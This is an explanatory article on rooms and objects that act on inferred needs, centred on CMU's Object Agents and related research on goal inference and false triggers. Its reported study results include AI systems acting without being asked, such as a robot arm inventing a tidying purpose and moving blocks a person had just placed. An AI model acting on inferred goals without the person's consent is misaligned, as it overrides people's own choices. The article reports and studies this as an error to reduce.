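# Rooms and objects that act on inferred needs: how they work and how they can be made safe

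## How a system that watches a room and moves objects works

A proactive system decides whether, when and how to act without being given a task, whereas most household machines follow a command or a timetable. In the systems covered here, cameras watch a room, software estimates what the people in it need, and motors move an object or a piece of furniture to meet that need. The best-known example is Object Agents, a set of mugs, staplers and trivets (heat-proof stands for hot pans) that ride on small wheeled bases. Violet Yinuo Han, Jesse Gonzalez, Christina Yang, Zhiruo Wang, Scott Hudson and Alexandra Ion of Carnegie Mellon University presented it in the paper *Towards Unobtrusive Physical AI* at UIST 2025, a conference on user-interface technology.

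*Robot Coffee Cups?*, Reed's article for the technology site CNET, opens with an imagined scene in a possible future kitchen. Someone takes a hot tray of cookies out of the oven, turns to the counter and realises that there is nothing to set the tray on. Trivets roll out of storage and stop where the tray is about to land. To do this, the system has to recognise correctly that there is a tray, that it is hot, that it is on its way to the counter, and that nothing lies under the spot where it will come down.

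The pipeline description below draws on Carnegie Mellon University's own account, *CMU Researchers Use AI To Turn Everyday Objects Into Proactive Assistants*, and on the lab's public demonstration code, interactive-structures' *Object Agents*. The code may differ in detail from the system in the paper. Neither source gives accuracy figures.

### From the ceiling to the trivet

A camera on the ceiling records the scene. The demonstration code uses two cameras. One looks straight down at the tabletop and supplies the map for planning movement, while the other films the person and what they are doing. This stage outputs ordinary colour video, which does not measure temperature. A tray at 200 °C looks the same as it did fresh from the cupboard, so the later stages can infer heat only from circumstantial evidence such as the mitts and the open oven door.

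Next, the software has to locate objects. The code uses YOLO ("you only look once"), a family of image-recognition models that draw a labelled box around each object they recognise in a frame. A calibration step then converts positions in the image into positions on the table. That conversion is exact only for points on the tabletop. Suppose the camera hangs at height *H* above the table, and someone holds a tray at height *z*, at a horizontal distance *d* from the point directly under the camera. The line of sight through the tray meets the table at a distance *dH*/(*H* − *z*) from that point, so the software places the tray too far out by *dz*/(*H* − *z*). In an illustrative case, with the camera 2 metres above the table and the tray 30 centimetres above it and half a metre off centre, the error is almost 9 centimetres, enough to put a small trivet under the tray's rim instead of its middle.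 The error shrinks to zero as the tray reaches the table, but the trivet should be in place before then. Software can correct for the tray's height if it can estimate it.

It is unclear whether the system tracks the position of people as well as objects. Carnegie Mellon University describes a camera that tracks the position of objects, and the summary of the code also mentions object tracking but not the coordinates of a body or a hand. EnTech Online's *Everyday Objects That Move and Help* adds that the camera monitors how people move around, but gives no source. The better evidence suggests that the system locates objects as points on a map but mainly describes what the person is doing. If so, the software may register that someone is reaching across the counter without having coordinates for their forearm.

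In the third step, a vision-language model turns pictures into sentences. Such a model takes images and text as input and produces text, such as a plan or a description of a scene. It typically converts the image into a long series of numbers that a language model can process alongside words, then generates its description a word or part of a word at a time. The output is a plausible description rather than a measurement. In the demonstration code, a component called the Frame Descriptor analyses individual frames for human activity, and another, the Narrator, maintains a running story of what has happened.

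The system needs a Narrator because a single frame can be ambiguous. A frame of a person in mitts holding a tray in front of an open oven could equally show the tray going in or coming out, and only earlier frames can settle which. If the Narrator recorded the tray going in ten minutes before, the system can easily infer that it is now coming out. If the system has only just started, or someone blocked the view, it has to guess.

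Even a good description, such as "A person in oven mitts is carrying a baking tray from the oven towards the counter," leaves out details. It doesn't specify whether the cook is one step from the counter or four, or whether they are strolling or rushing because the tray is burning through a mitt. It also omits the clear patch of stovetop the cook has just glanced at. The frames held some of this information, and a more detailed prompt could recover part of it, but the next model can use only the details that someone thought to ask for.

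A language model can also work from a three-dimensional digital copy of a kitchen instead of a text description. In HomeBody, a system from Stanford and Caltech, a humanoid robot surveys the room with cameras and a laser scanner to build this copy, which records where things are even when they are out of sight. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf*, however, HomeBody works on instruction in a kitchen where nothing else is moving, and the robot stands idle between movements while its language model computes. Someone holding a hot tray is unlikely to wait for that. Object Agents also uses a geometric map, made from an overhead camera, but only to guide the wheels, and it infers what the person wants from text.

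A language model then infers a goal from the running story. This component, called the Goal Generator in the code, receives the recent activity and the last goal it produced. Including the last goal should keep the system from switching goals at every frame, but it also means that an early mistake can affect later goals. For the tray, the output might be "put the hot tray down safely". Uncertainty can be lost at this step, because a sentence that names a goal looks the same whether the model had one candidate or five close ones, and the code's summary includes no probability for the goal.

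The Action Generator then chooses a movement that would serve the goal. It relies on a file that a person writes in advance to describe what each object can be used for. Without an entry in that file, the system has only the object's label and bounding box. The sample entry describes a coffee mug as able to hold liquids or small items, with a handle for grasping and an opening at the top for pouring. A trivet would need a similar entry, presumably with a line about hot dishes. Çelebi (2025), in *CMU researchers develop self-moving objects powered by AI*, describes the system using the same kind of information to turn a mug so that its handle faces the user.

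Before anything moves, one more model, the Alignment Checker, tests whether the proposed action fits the goal. This helps catch unsuitable actions, such as sending the stapler to meet the tray, but it can do little about a wrong goal. If the cook means to rest the tray on the stovetop and the Goal Generator has produced "put the tray on the counter", placing a trivet on the counter fits that goal and passes the check. As the code's summary describes it, the check compares two of the system's own outputs, neither of which contains the cook's actual plan.

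The rest is ordinary robotics. A route planner takes the trivet's position, its destination and a hand-drawn mask of the area in which movement is allowed, and searches for a path with A\*, a standard algorithm from the 1960s. A\* keeps a list of positions it could try next and always extends the one with the lowest value of *g* + *h*, where *g* is the cost of getting there from the start and *h* is an estimate of the remaining cost. If *h* never overestimates, A\* returns the lowest-cost route on the map. The planner does not account for an arm that comes down after it has finished, or one that was never included as an obstacle.

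The commands go by Bluetooth to the base under the trivet, which carries a microcontroller, motors and batteries. Çelebi stresses that the objects contain no AI and that one central system runs the whole environment. Each base steers by driving its wheels at different speeds. It can go forward, curve or spin on the spot, but it cannot slide sideways, so a trivet that stops 5 centimetres to the left of its target has to turn, roll and perhaps turn back. The code's list of what each moving object needs includes Bluetooth, motor control and the drive, but no sensor for contact, weight or heat. That list is unfinished (part of the hardware guide still reads "TODO"), so the omission is only weak evidence that the bases lack such a sensor. A base without one would depend on the cameras to detect a hand in front of it or a tray that has landed on top.

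### False triggers and missed needs

Together, these losses produce two basic errors. A false trigger is an intervention when none was needed, as when the trivet rolls out even though the cook is putting the tray into the oven or plans to set it on the stovetop. A missed need is a failure to help when help was needed, as when the tray is hot and the counter is bare but the trivet doesn't move. The trivet can also set off at the right moment but end up in the wrong place. The system has then responded to a real need without helping the cook, and may have made things worse if the trivet is where the cook was going to lean with the other hand. A careful evaluation would have to count these cases separately.

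A false trigger is easy to notice because something moves, but a missed need goes unrecorded unless someone reviews the video afterwards and marks every moment when help would have been welcome. Demonstrations therefore tend to make a system seem to miss fewer needs than it does.

The two errors also occur at very different rates, because at most moments in a kitchen nothing needs to be moved. In a hypothetical example, a system reassesses the scene every five seconds during two hours of cooking, which makes 1,440 decisions, and the cook needs something moved at six of them. If the system catches all six and wrongly acts at 1 percent of the others, it will make about 14 unwanted movements and 6 useful ones. Most of its movements would be unwanted even though 99 percent of its decisions were right, so even if a single accuracy figure were available for Object Agents, it would be a poor measure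 of how useful the system is.

The harm from a false trigger depends on what the system does in response. Google Research's *Sensible Agent*, a framework that also appeared at UIST 2025, anticipates a user's intentions too, but it offers suggestions in augmented reality, which overlays digital content on the user's surroundings. A bad suggestion distracts the user and may annoy them, while a trivet moved to the wrong place takes up counter space and has to be put back.

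### What the prototype has shown

Neither the university's account nor the code's documentation gives an evaluation design, a number of participants or a count of either error. They support only the claim that the lab built a working system that runs from camera to wheels and can produce suitable movements in scenes the lab chose. For each table, somebody also has to photograph the empty surface, draw the mask, calibrate the camera view and, for a new kind of object, possibly retrain the detector. A kitchen counter that the cook rearranges every evening is a harder setting than a table prepared in this way.

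Çelebi reports Ion's view that the technology is "not that far off" from deployment, provided the public accepts overhead cameras. That may be true of the hardware, which is simple. But whether the inference is ready depends on how often it is wrong in an unprepared room, which Ion's condition about cameras does not address.

The case for the design itself is stronger. Çelebi lists several problems with large humanoid robots that the lab wanted to avoid: they can do damage when they malfunction, some people find their human-like appearance off-putting, and reliable dexterity is still difficult. A trivet on wheels avoids the dexterity problem almost entirely because no robot hand has to pick it up, but it can only do a trivet's job, and only on the surface where it already stands. Han adds that people already trust familiar objects. The researchers also put a knife on wheels, which is not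 as harmless as a trivet, and Çelebi writes that they set it up so that the blade always faced away from people. To follow such a rule, the system needs either some estimate of where people are or a table that they approach from only one side.

### Origins, and the shelf

The idea is older than the models that now drive it. Mark Weiser, of the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, argued in *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991) that computers should recede into ordinary surroundings until people use them without noticing, and he called this ubiquitous computing. At the end of the 1990s, Michael Beigl, Hans-Werner Gellersen and Albrecht Schmidt at the University of Karlsruhe built the Mediacup, a coffee cup with a processor, temperature and movement sensors, and an infrared transmitter in its base. The Mediacup could report that it was full of something hot, but it could not move itself.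 LayMo, another Carnegie Mellon project, adds movement. *Motion Granted*, an article on the electronics site Hackster.io, describes it as a thin layer that attaches under small objects and lets them move, so that a lost tool could cross a cluttered workbench by itself. Object Agents combines movement with inference and puts the sensing in the ceiling instead of the object. This gives the system a view of the person, but it loses the Mediacup's direct measurement of temperature, which the trivet could use most.

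The lab aims to go well beyond tabletops. In the talk abstract *Human-centered Physical AI*, Ion names bottles, desks, chairs and walls as things that should adapt to people's needs. On its home page, *Human-Centered Physical AI*, the Interactive Structures Lab puts "augmenting humans" above "automating tasks". Ion's example of the next step is a shelf that folds out of the wall when someone comes home with a bag of groceries, so the person can put the bag down while taking off a coat.

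The shelf is easier for the pipeline than the trivet in one respect, because it can only fold out or fold back and so has no route to plan. But the trivet moves within a mask on a table, while the shelf unfolds into the space where people walk, so the system would need to know where the person is standing as well as what they are doing. Members of the same group already work on structures of this size. Gonzalez builds walls and floors that reconfigure themselves, and has been developing software that recognises what people intend and composes the structure's movements in response. *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture* (Gonzalez, Khanuja and colleagues, 2026) continues this work on shape-changing buildings. Ion was speaking on a university podcast when she offered the shelf as something to imagine, and Carnegie Mellon University writes only that the team has started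 to study ways of extending the approach to other parts of homes and offices.

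## What it means to act without being asked

Whether a system is proactive depends on where the task came from, which the system's movement alone cannot show. For example, a shelf might fold out of the wall when someone comes home with groceries. A switch on the front door and a motor could do this without a language model, though the shelf would then come out for every visitor too. The shelf could also make the same movement because the person said "take this bag", or because a light on the wall signaled that the shelf was available and the person nodded.

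A passive system chooses an action *a* = *f*(*o*, *r*, *g*) based on observations *o*, standing rules *r* and a task *g* that somebody supplied. A proactive system receives no task, so its action is *a* = *f*(*o*, *r*). It infers a goal from what the cameras show and from rules as general as "help the people in this room".

The door switch also fits this definition, since nobody gives it a task at the time it acts. But whoever wired it decided in advance when it would act and what it would do, so its rule already contains the task. The instruction "Help the people in this room" specifies neither. To separate proactive systems from ordinary automation, the definition therefore needs a second condition, that no standing rule settles in advance both when the system acts and what it does.

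A capable robot told to "take this bag" may plan every movement itself. HomeBody, the kitchen robot, has this kind of autonomy, but it acts only on instruction. A system that only suggests has the opposite limitation. It may infer the same need as a system that moves furniture, but a person still decides whether anything happens. *Does It Affect You?* (2022), a study of robot tutors, describes a scale of initiative from no action to outright intervention. A system that only suggests stops partway along that scale.

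Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, sort robots by the information they lack. A reactive robot knows both the person's goal and how the person will pursue it. In "collaborative" proactivity, the robot knows the goal but has to work out how the person will pursue it, as on an assembly line where each worker prefers to do the steps in a different order. In "unprompted" proactivity, it knows neither. Only unprompted proactivity meets the definition above, because a robot that knows the goal has, in effect, received a task.

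### A thermostat, a vacuum cleaner and a car

A robot vacuum that runs on a timer is not proactive, even if it navigates around chairs well, because someone told it in advance when to clean.

A thermostat that learns a schedule is harder to classify. It records when people turn the heating up and down, then begins to do so before they reach for the dial. Nobody told it to aim for 20 °C at half past six. It inferred that target, so it is proactive about time and temperature. It doesn't choose what kind of help to give, because it can only heat or stop heating. If the owner reviews the learned schedule and approves it, the thermostat is then following a timetable, even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

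Automatic emergency braking is automation that includes a forecast, even though the driver never asks the car to brake. The car estimates the time to a collision by dividing the gap by the closing speed (20 metres at 10 metres per second leaves 2 seconds), and brakes if that time gets too short and the driver has not reacted. It counts as automation because the manufacturer chose the goal, the condition and the response. Recognising a pedestrian takes a learned model rather than a simple rule, but the model is used only to detect whether the condition holds, not to select the response.

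The distinction affects how these systems can be tested. Engineers can put a dummy pedestrian on a test track because they know in advance what the car should do, but nobody can list every occasion on which a kitchen should move a trivet.

### Other uses of the word

Researchers use "proactive" to mean several different things. *The Individual-Targeting Assumption* (2026), a review of robots among groups of people, uses a broad working definition in which a robot is proactive if it takes charge, shows anticipatory behaviour, or offers help without waiting for a command or prompt. Even a robot that only offers directions qualifies.

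*Visual Proactivity* (2026) defines anticipation as predicting what a person will do, and proactivity as taking the initiative and guiding what they do. In its example, a person is about to hand something to a robot at one spot, notices the robot heading for another, and goes there instead. This definition of proactivity is wider than the one used here because it includes a robot that has a task, in this case receiving the object. It is also narrower because it requires influencing a person, while a trivet that rolls under a tray might influence nobody and still be proactive by the definition used here. Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu also separate the two ideas in *Anticipation and Proactivity*, and found in a handover study with 24 volunteers that people could tell the two behaviours apart.

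The label "reactive" can even refer to a system that infers needs. *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a "reactive" robot helped when it detected that someone needed help, and a "proactive" one helped whenever it could. Nobody had to ask either robot for help. People worked best with the proactive robot, although most said they would rather control the timing themselves. Because the reactive robot was the one inferring needs, this result is not evidence that inferring needs works better.

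Defining proactivity by the source of the task helps identify a particular kind of error. If a robot misunderstands a person's order, someone can check the result against the order. A proactive system has no such order, which is why the Alignment Checker in Object Agents can do little about a wrong goal.

### What someone intends, and what would go badly

In *Two ways to make your robot proactive*, Buyukgoz, Grosinger and colleagues (2022) present two programs that find a goal when nobody gives them one. One reasons about what the person intends, and the other about which futures would be bad. They ran both on the same simulated morning at home.

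The intention program has a list of four things the person might be about to do: go hiking, go for a walk, watch television or read a book. Each takes four steps. For the hike, the person needs a backpack, a compass and a water bottle, and then has to leave the house. At every change, a planner computes the shortest sequence of steps *θ*<sub>g</sub>(*s*) that would lead from the current state *s* to each goal *g*, and the program assumes that the person is pursuing the goal with the fewest steps left:

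*ĝ* = argmin<sub>g</sub> length(*θ*<sub>g</sub>(*s*))

At breakfast all four goals are four steps away, and the program does nothing when there is a tie. When the person picks up the backpack, the hike is three steps away and the other goals are still four, so the robot fetches the water bottle. It would do the same if the person had picked up the backpack only to put it in a cupboard, because putting things away is not one of the four goals.

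The prediction program has no notion of a hike. It has a model of how the household will change if the robot does nothing, and a score Des(*s*) between 0 and 1 for how desirable each state is. For an action *α* available now, the case for acting is

min(1 − Des(*s*), Bnf(*α*, *s*))

where the benefit Bnf is the desirability of the state that the action would bring about. The formula takes the smaller of the two numbers, so a strong case needs both a bad situation and an action that would improve it. Other versions of the formula apply the same idea to states one or two steps ahead. After breakfast there are dirty dishes, which lower the state's score to 0.6, and the program proposes to clean them with a strength of 0.4.

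When the person is holding a backpack and there are dirty dishes in the kitchen, one program brings a water bottle and the other washes the dishes. Both actions are reasonable. Buyukgoz and colleagues also built a combined program that scores both proposals on one scale and picks the higher. It picks the bottle, which scores 0.5 against 0.4 for the dishes. But the 0.5 depends on a fixed adjustment that they chose, and they note that scoring dirty dishes more harshly would have reversed the outcome.

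The difference matters more once everything is packed. The intention program then tells the person that they are ready to leave, while the prediction program predicts rain or hail and warns them. The combined program selects the warning. Inferring intent can only help with what someone is already trying to do, whereas predicting future states can identify a need they have not noticed, but somebody must decide which states are good for them. The researchers supplied the scores, the list of goals and the model of the household. They ran a single scenario with typed input and no physical robot, which shows that the two methods can lead to different actions but not how often either would be right in a home.

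Object Agents works from a person's intentions, as when it infers that a cook wants to put down a hot tray. Emergency braking is a simple case of the other approach, which works from predicted outcomes. The only outcome it tries to prevent is a collision, which it does by braking.

### Learning the household's habits

Neither program can use the fact that there was coffee at eight yesterday to predict coffee at eight today. Patel and Chernova (2022), in *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling*, tried to learn such habits from the movements of objects. A neural network took a sequence of snapshots of where each object in a household was and predicted which objects would soon move and where to. The robot's task was to put them there first. The dataset, HOMER, covered more than 50 days in each of five simulated households.

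Patel, Prakash and Chernova (2023), in *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance*, added a label for what the person was doing, when one was available, and a memory of what had happened earlier. Their model, SLaTe-PRO, compresses each change in the household into a list of numbers, predicts the next list from the earlier ones and the time of day, and converts it back into likely positions for the objects. They scored it with F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both kinds of error:

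F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

Here *TP* counts correct predictions, *FP* counts predicted events that did not happen, and *FN* counts events that happened but were not predicted. In three simulated households with 24 kinds of activity, the score rose from 0.43 with the earlier method to 0.57, and to 0.60 when the robot could ask a few questions a day. Performance fell by 26 percent on less consistent activities. Some choices, such as cereal or oatmeal, came with no visible clue, so even a model with complete observations could do no better than chance on them.

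All these scores come from replaying a fixed record, in which the person never reacts to the robot. If the robot puts a cereal bowl on the counter and the person wanted it on the dining table, the replay counts one wrong prediction and continues as if the bowl had never moved. Patel and Chernova's 2026 work replaced the recording with a user simulated by the small language model GPT-4o mini, who could accept what the robot did, undo it, or move the object to where the user wanted it. They also tested a more recent routine predictor called STREAK, a plain language model prompted with up to two weeks of activity, and their own method, GAP.

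| Method | F1 on replayed record | F1 with adapting user | Net user actions saved | User actions disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.216 | 2.1% | 18.1% |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.002 | −159.9% | 10.6% |
| Plain language model | not given | 0.076 | −174.5% | 62.1% |
| GAP | not given | 0.388 | 17.7% | 11.7% |
| Oracle that knows the next moves | not given | 0.617 | 44.4% | 8.2% |

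"Net user actions saved" is the number of movements the robot spared the user minus the number the user made to undo its work, with the result divided by the number the user would have made alone. With STREAK, for every 100 movements the user would have made alone, the user made about 160 more movements to undo the robot's work than the robot saved. A wrong placement puts the household in a state absent from the training data, which makes the next prediction more likely to be wrong too. The researchers also retrained each model every five days on records that included the robot's mistakes.

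GAP copes better partly because it groups movements under goals. A language model reads the logs and names the goals (such as "cereal or oatmeal breakfast"), so GAP can still recognise breakfast when the bowl is in an odd place. The planner then checks the timing and how often the user has accepted that placement before, and for a while it doesn't repeat a move the user has just rejected. Of GAP's actions towards a current goal, 62 percent were right, compared with 53 percent of those towards a goal it expected later.

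The size of the older methods' decline is uncertain because it depends on how the user is simulated. With a scripted user who never deliberately undid anything, STREAK saved 20.3 percent of actions instead of adding 159.9 percent, and GAP saved 30.8 percent. Real people probably fall somewhere between the two, and Patel and Chernova say that user studies should check their simulated user. The plain language model was also weak by current standards. The drop in F1 holds despite these doubts, as it was large with both kinds of user.

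### Waiting for something on the table to change

A robot can also consider only what has just changed, not what happened last week. In *Event-Driven Proactive Assistive Manipulation with Grounded Vision-Language Planning*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) put a small robot arm beside a table of number blocks. When a person lays out "2 + 3 =", the arm should place the 5 without being told that the game is arithmetic.

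A depth and colour camera monitors the table for movement. When the movement stops, the software keeps two still pictures, one from before the person touched anything and one from after. It numbers every object in the later picture and sends both pictures to a vision-language model. The model may answer only with "pick", "place" or "wait", and it refers to objects by number, so it doesn't have to estimate coordinates. The robot arm's controller looks up the objects' positions, checks that the plan is possible, carries it out and checks the table again.

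In 20 trials where the right block was available, the arm completed the equation 19 times. In the one failure, it chose the right block but bumped into neighbouring ones. In 20 more trials no block fitted, so the arm should have waited, but it did so only 12 times. In seven of the eight failures the evidence was ambiguous, and the model typically made up another purpose, such as tidying, and proposed moving blocks that the person had just put down. Without the picture from before the change, the arm succeeded in only 12 of the 20 solvable trials and 5 of the 20 unsolvable ones.

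It is debatable whether this counts as proactive. Buyukgoz and colleagues contrast proactive systems with reactive ones, which respond to requests "or external events", and a finished movement is an external event. The arm's model also has a written prompt to anticipate the person's next move. But the event only determines when the model runs, and the prompt doesn't mention equations, so the model still has to infer the goal from the pictures.

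Researchers can test how much an explicit task helps in this set-up by adding a one-sentence instruction. Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) did this across 120 events in *Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes*. They kept the equations and added two tasks: sorting fruit and vegetables onto mats, and fetching a potato when the person puts down a peeler. The arm responded appropriately in 95.0 percent of events with no task, 95.8 percent with an explicit instruction, and 90.8 percent with a vague one such as "help the human organize the items on the table". With no task, it completed the job by itself in 87.5 percent of events, and in another nine events it asked the person to choose between objects, which also counted as appropriate.

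The researchers then staged 60 events in which no action was right. The arm picked something up in 50.0 percent of them when given an explicit instruction and in 23.3 percent when given no task. Being told to complete an equation seems to make the model more likely to try even when it can't. Leaving the task out barely hurt performance when there was one right answer, and it reduced false triggers when there was none. This is encouraging, but the researchers designed the 120 main events to have exactly one correct response each, whereas in a kitchen there may be several or none.

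One design choice may cause some of the remaining false triggers. To save time, the software cuts off the model's written reasoning once it has chosen the same object three times in a row, then asks for a final plan using that object, so the model can no longer choose to wait. The shortcut helps when there is a right action, since the rate of appropriate responses fell to 75.8 percent without it, but it could also make an object move based on an early guess. The published results for events with no right action do not separate the two effects.

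The method is also slow by design. It starts reasoning only after the person has finished an action, and the median delay from that point was about nine seconds. Carrying a hot tray doesn't change anything on the counter, so the system would detect the tray only after someone had put it down. Querying the model every one or two seconds instead reduced the share of appropriate responses to around 30 percent, largely because the images showed people in the middle of a movement.

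### Furniture with a motor and no inference

For walls and tables, the machinery is more advanced than the software that would decide when to use it. Gonzalez and colleagues adapted an earlier shape-changing surface into a robotic wall with three separate columns on vertical rails two metres long. An operator can remotely change the mechanical constraints inside each column so that, as it moves, it either stays flat and rigid or curves outwards to form a shelf or an awning. The shape is stable enough to hold a laptop, a backpack, cookware or books.

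The wall had no program for inferring what people wanted. In the trial with 12 participants, a researcher watched and listened to them, predicted what they wanted, and operated the wall accordingly, a method known as "Wizard of Oz". The trial therefore provides some evidence of how people behave with such a wall, but none of how often software would correctly predict what they want.

Other moving furniture exists mostly as prototypes too. *Tables Got Moves* (2023), a review of the previous decade's research, found only fifteen designs for tables that change shape, orientation or position. In *Robotecture*, Wang, Wang and colleagues build surfaces from a sparse grid of motorised beams, with gaps that objects can pass through. They have demonstrated a few layouts and propose the same structure for room-sized furniture.

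Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that their wall's software keep a running estimate of what the person wants, instead of mapping each gesture or phrase to one response. The software would revise this estimate with every new piece of evidence, including where the person puts things down and what they mutter about the mess.

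## Inferred intent and how it goes wrong

Gonzalez and colleagues propose that their wall's software estimate what a person wants. That covers four things: the movement under way, the goal behind it, the need, and the person's preference about being helped. Software can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

### A hand moving towards a knife

Someone at a kitchen counter moves a hand towards a knife. The movement is the path of the hand, which a good tracker can predict about a second ahead. The goal is what the person is trying to bring about, which might be sliced bread, a clean knife, or a knife that the toddler can't reach. The need is whatever would help, whether or not the person has noticed it, such as a chopping board if the loaf is on bare marble. The preference is whether and how the person wants to be helped. Many people, for example, would not want anything on the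 counter to move while they are holding a knife.

The system may correctly predict that the person will pick up the knife but still get the goal wrong, because the person is clearing up and doesn't plan to cut the bread. If the person does mean to slice the loaf, the system may get the need wrong and send a board when there is already one under the tea towel. Even if there is no board within reach, the person may want to fetch one themselves because they know which board had onions on it. A correct estimate of that preference would still not be permission, which only the person can give.

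Rooms and objects that infer needs can observe only a person's movement. Liu and colleagues describe intention as the unobserved internal states behind observable behaviour, and needs and preferences are no easier to observe. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) notes that the same cue can imply different needs depending on the user, the context and what happened earlier. Its robot therefore keeps a memory, built up over days, of how one particular user has acted and what help they have received. In *PARAssist* (2026), a vision-language model proposes several tasks that would fit the scene, and a separate model of the user's preferences about assistance ranks them. However, the person has already asked for something, because PARAssist starts from an ambiguous request.

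A system also can't tell from a person's disability what kind of help they want. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), a diary study with blind and low-vision people, participants wanted an assistant to act as "extra eyes" that fill gaps without replacing their remaining vision or other senses. Some also wanted it to take more initiative in particular situations, for example by warning them that the receipt they were photographing was upside down. A single setting for whether someone likes being helped would capture neither preference.

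*EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) found that models were better at identifying a person's goal than at predicting their next action. Models and people were shown clips from head-mounted cameras and answered multiple-choice questions about the wearer. Given enough context, most models picked the right goal more than 80 percent of the time, against nearly 90 percent for people. On what the wearer would do next, the models managed about 50 percent and people 77 percent. The comparison is a little unfair to the models' ability to predict actions, because the goal questions had three options instead of four, and the wrong actions were chosen to fit the true goal. The human figures come from only four participants, all colleagues of the researchers. Still, a system that moves objects needs to predict the next action so that it can keep them out of the person's way. Knowing that someone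 is making a sandwich does not reveal whether their hand will go to the knife or the fridge.

### Inference over goals

The standard way to reason from behaviour to goals is Bayes' rule. For a goal *g* and observations *o*,

P(*g* | *o*) ∝ P(*o* | *g*) × P(*g*)

P(*g*), the prior, is how probable the goal was before the person moved. P(*o* | *g*), the likelihood, is how probable this behaviour would be if the person had that goal. The posterior is the probability of each goal given what the cameras recorded. It equals the prior times the likelihood, divided by the sum of these products over all goals so that the probabilities sum to 1.

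The table applies this to the knife example, using invented numbers. The hand takes the observed path 80 percent of the time if the person means to slice the loaf or wash the knife, and 40 percent of the time if they want the salt behind it. The fingers close on the handle 90 percent of the time if the person means to slice or wash, and 5 percent of the time if they want the salt. The person turns towards the sink 80 percent of the time if they mean to wash the knife, and 10 percent of the time if they have either of the other goals.

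| Goal | Before moving | Hand heads for knife | Fingers close on handle | Person turns to sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slice the loaf | 50% | 59% | 71% | 24% |
| Wash the knife | 20% | 24% | 28% | 76% |
| Reach the salt | 30% | 18% | 1% | under 1% |

Slicing stays exactly two and a half times as probable as washing until the person turns, because both goals involve the same reach and the same grip. A sharper camera would not help to separate them. The ratio comes entirely from the prior, which has to be based on other information, such as the household habits that Patel and Chernova tried to learn.

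The likelihoods need a source too. A common assumption is that people tend towards efficient routes, which gives

P(path | *g*) ∝ exp(−*β* × extra cost of the path for *g*)

When *β* is large, even a small detour is strong evidence against a goal. When *β* is zero, the path carries no information. The intention program of Buyukgoz and colleagues uses a related but cruder method. It picks the goal with the fewest steps left, uses no prior, and does not report how close the other goals were.

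The method's weak point is its list of goals. A goal missing from the list has a prior of zero, and no evidence can raise it. If the person is picking up the knife to hand it to someone, the table will never show that. Its columns will still add up to 100 percent, so the 71 percent for slicing is only the probability assuming that the person's goal is one of the three listed.

A language model doesn't need such a list, which is its main advantage in a kitchen. When prompted for the most likely goal, it can produce "hand the knife to her son" even if nobody thought of that goal beforehand. But the answer comes without a dependable probability. If the prompt requests a percentage, the model generates it the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing in that process ensures that goals labelled "80 percent" turn out to be right eight times in ten. A designer would have to check the percentages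 against outcomes (calibration) before using them to decide when to ask the person.

Inferring a goal is also harder without a list of options to choose from. For *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), 348 participants wore camera glasses and acted out scripted situations, such as standing over a recycling bin with an item that might not belong in it. Each of the 3,477 recordings had a known goal, which in the recycling example was to look up whether the item can be recycled. GPT-4.1 chose the right goal from four options 88 percent of the time. When it had to write the goal itself, its average relevance score was 55 percent, and no other model did better. The recordings were the same, so most of the difference comes from whether the model was given options or had to write its own. A language model scored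 the written goals, but its judgments matched those of human raters about as often as the raters' judgments matched each other. People also took the multiple-choice test on a subset of the recordings, with closely matched options. They scored 93 percent, and the best model on that subset scored 84 percent.

Contreras, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Utilizing Vision-Language Models as Action Models for Intent Recognition and Assistance*, propose combining the two approaches. A vision-language model scores how relevant each detected object is to an operator's stated mission, and a text-only model ranks the object labels. The robot uses those scores as a prior, combines them with evidence from the operator's behaviour, and takes over some of the work once the combined estimate passes a threshold. This keeps Bayes' rule while using a language model as the source of common sense. The proposal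 doesn't settle whether the scores should be treated as probabilities, and the researchers left evaluation of the full system to future work.

### Most moments call for nothing

In the earlier example of two hours' cooking, most movements were unwanted although 99 percent of the decisions were right. Bayes' rule shows which error rate matters most in such cases. Suppose 1 moment in 200 calls for help. The system catches 95 percent of those moments and wrongly acts in 2 percent of the rest. The share of its actions that anyone wanted is the needs it catches divided by everything it acts on:

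(0.95 × 0.005) / (0.95 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.995) ≈ 0.19

or about 19 percent. Catching every single need would raise this only to 20 percent. Cutting the false-trigger rate from 2 percent to half a percent would raise it to 49 percent. When needs are rare, nearly all the improvement has to come from staying still at the right times.

Requiring a second check to agree before anything moves could reduce unwanted actions. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, 92 percent of the actions would be wanted, but the system would catch only 90 percent of the needs. The real gain could be far smaller, because two models given the same frame will often make the same mistake, and so will one model given two frames taken a second apart.

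False triggers per minute are easier to interpret than a rate per "moment", which depends on how often the software checks. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports them for ProAgent, a system in which one model decides whether to respond and another works out the response. When ProAgent had only a standing role and no description of the event to watch for, it made 0.18 responses a minute, or about 11 an hour, that matched no moment marked by the annotators. GPT-6, a general-purpose model, made 1.32 a minute in the same test, or about 79 an hour. Some of these responses may have been welcome, since the count depends on what the annotators thought to mark. Clips collected for a benchmark also probably contain more events than a quiet afternoon at home, so the hourly figures can't be applied directly to homes.

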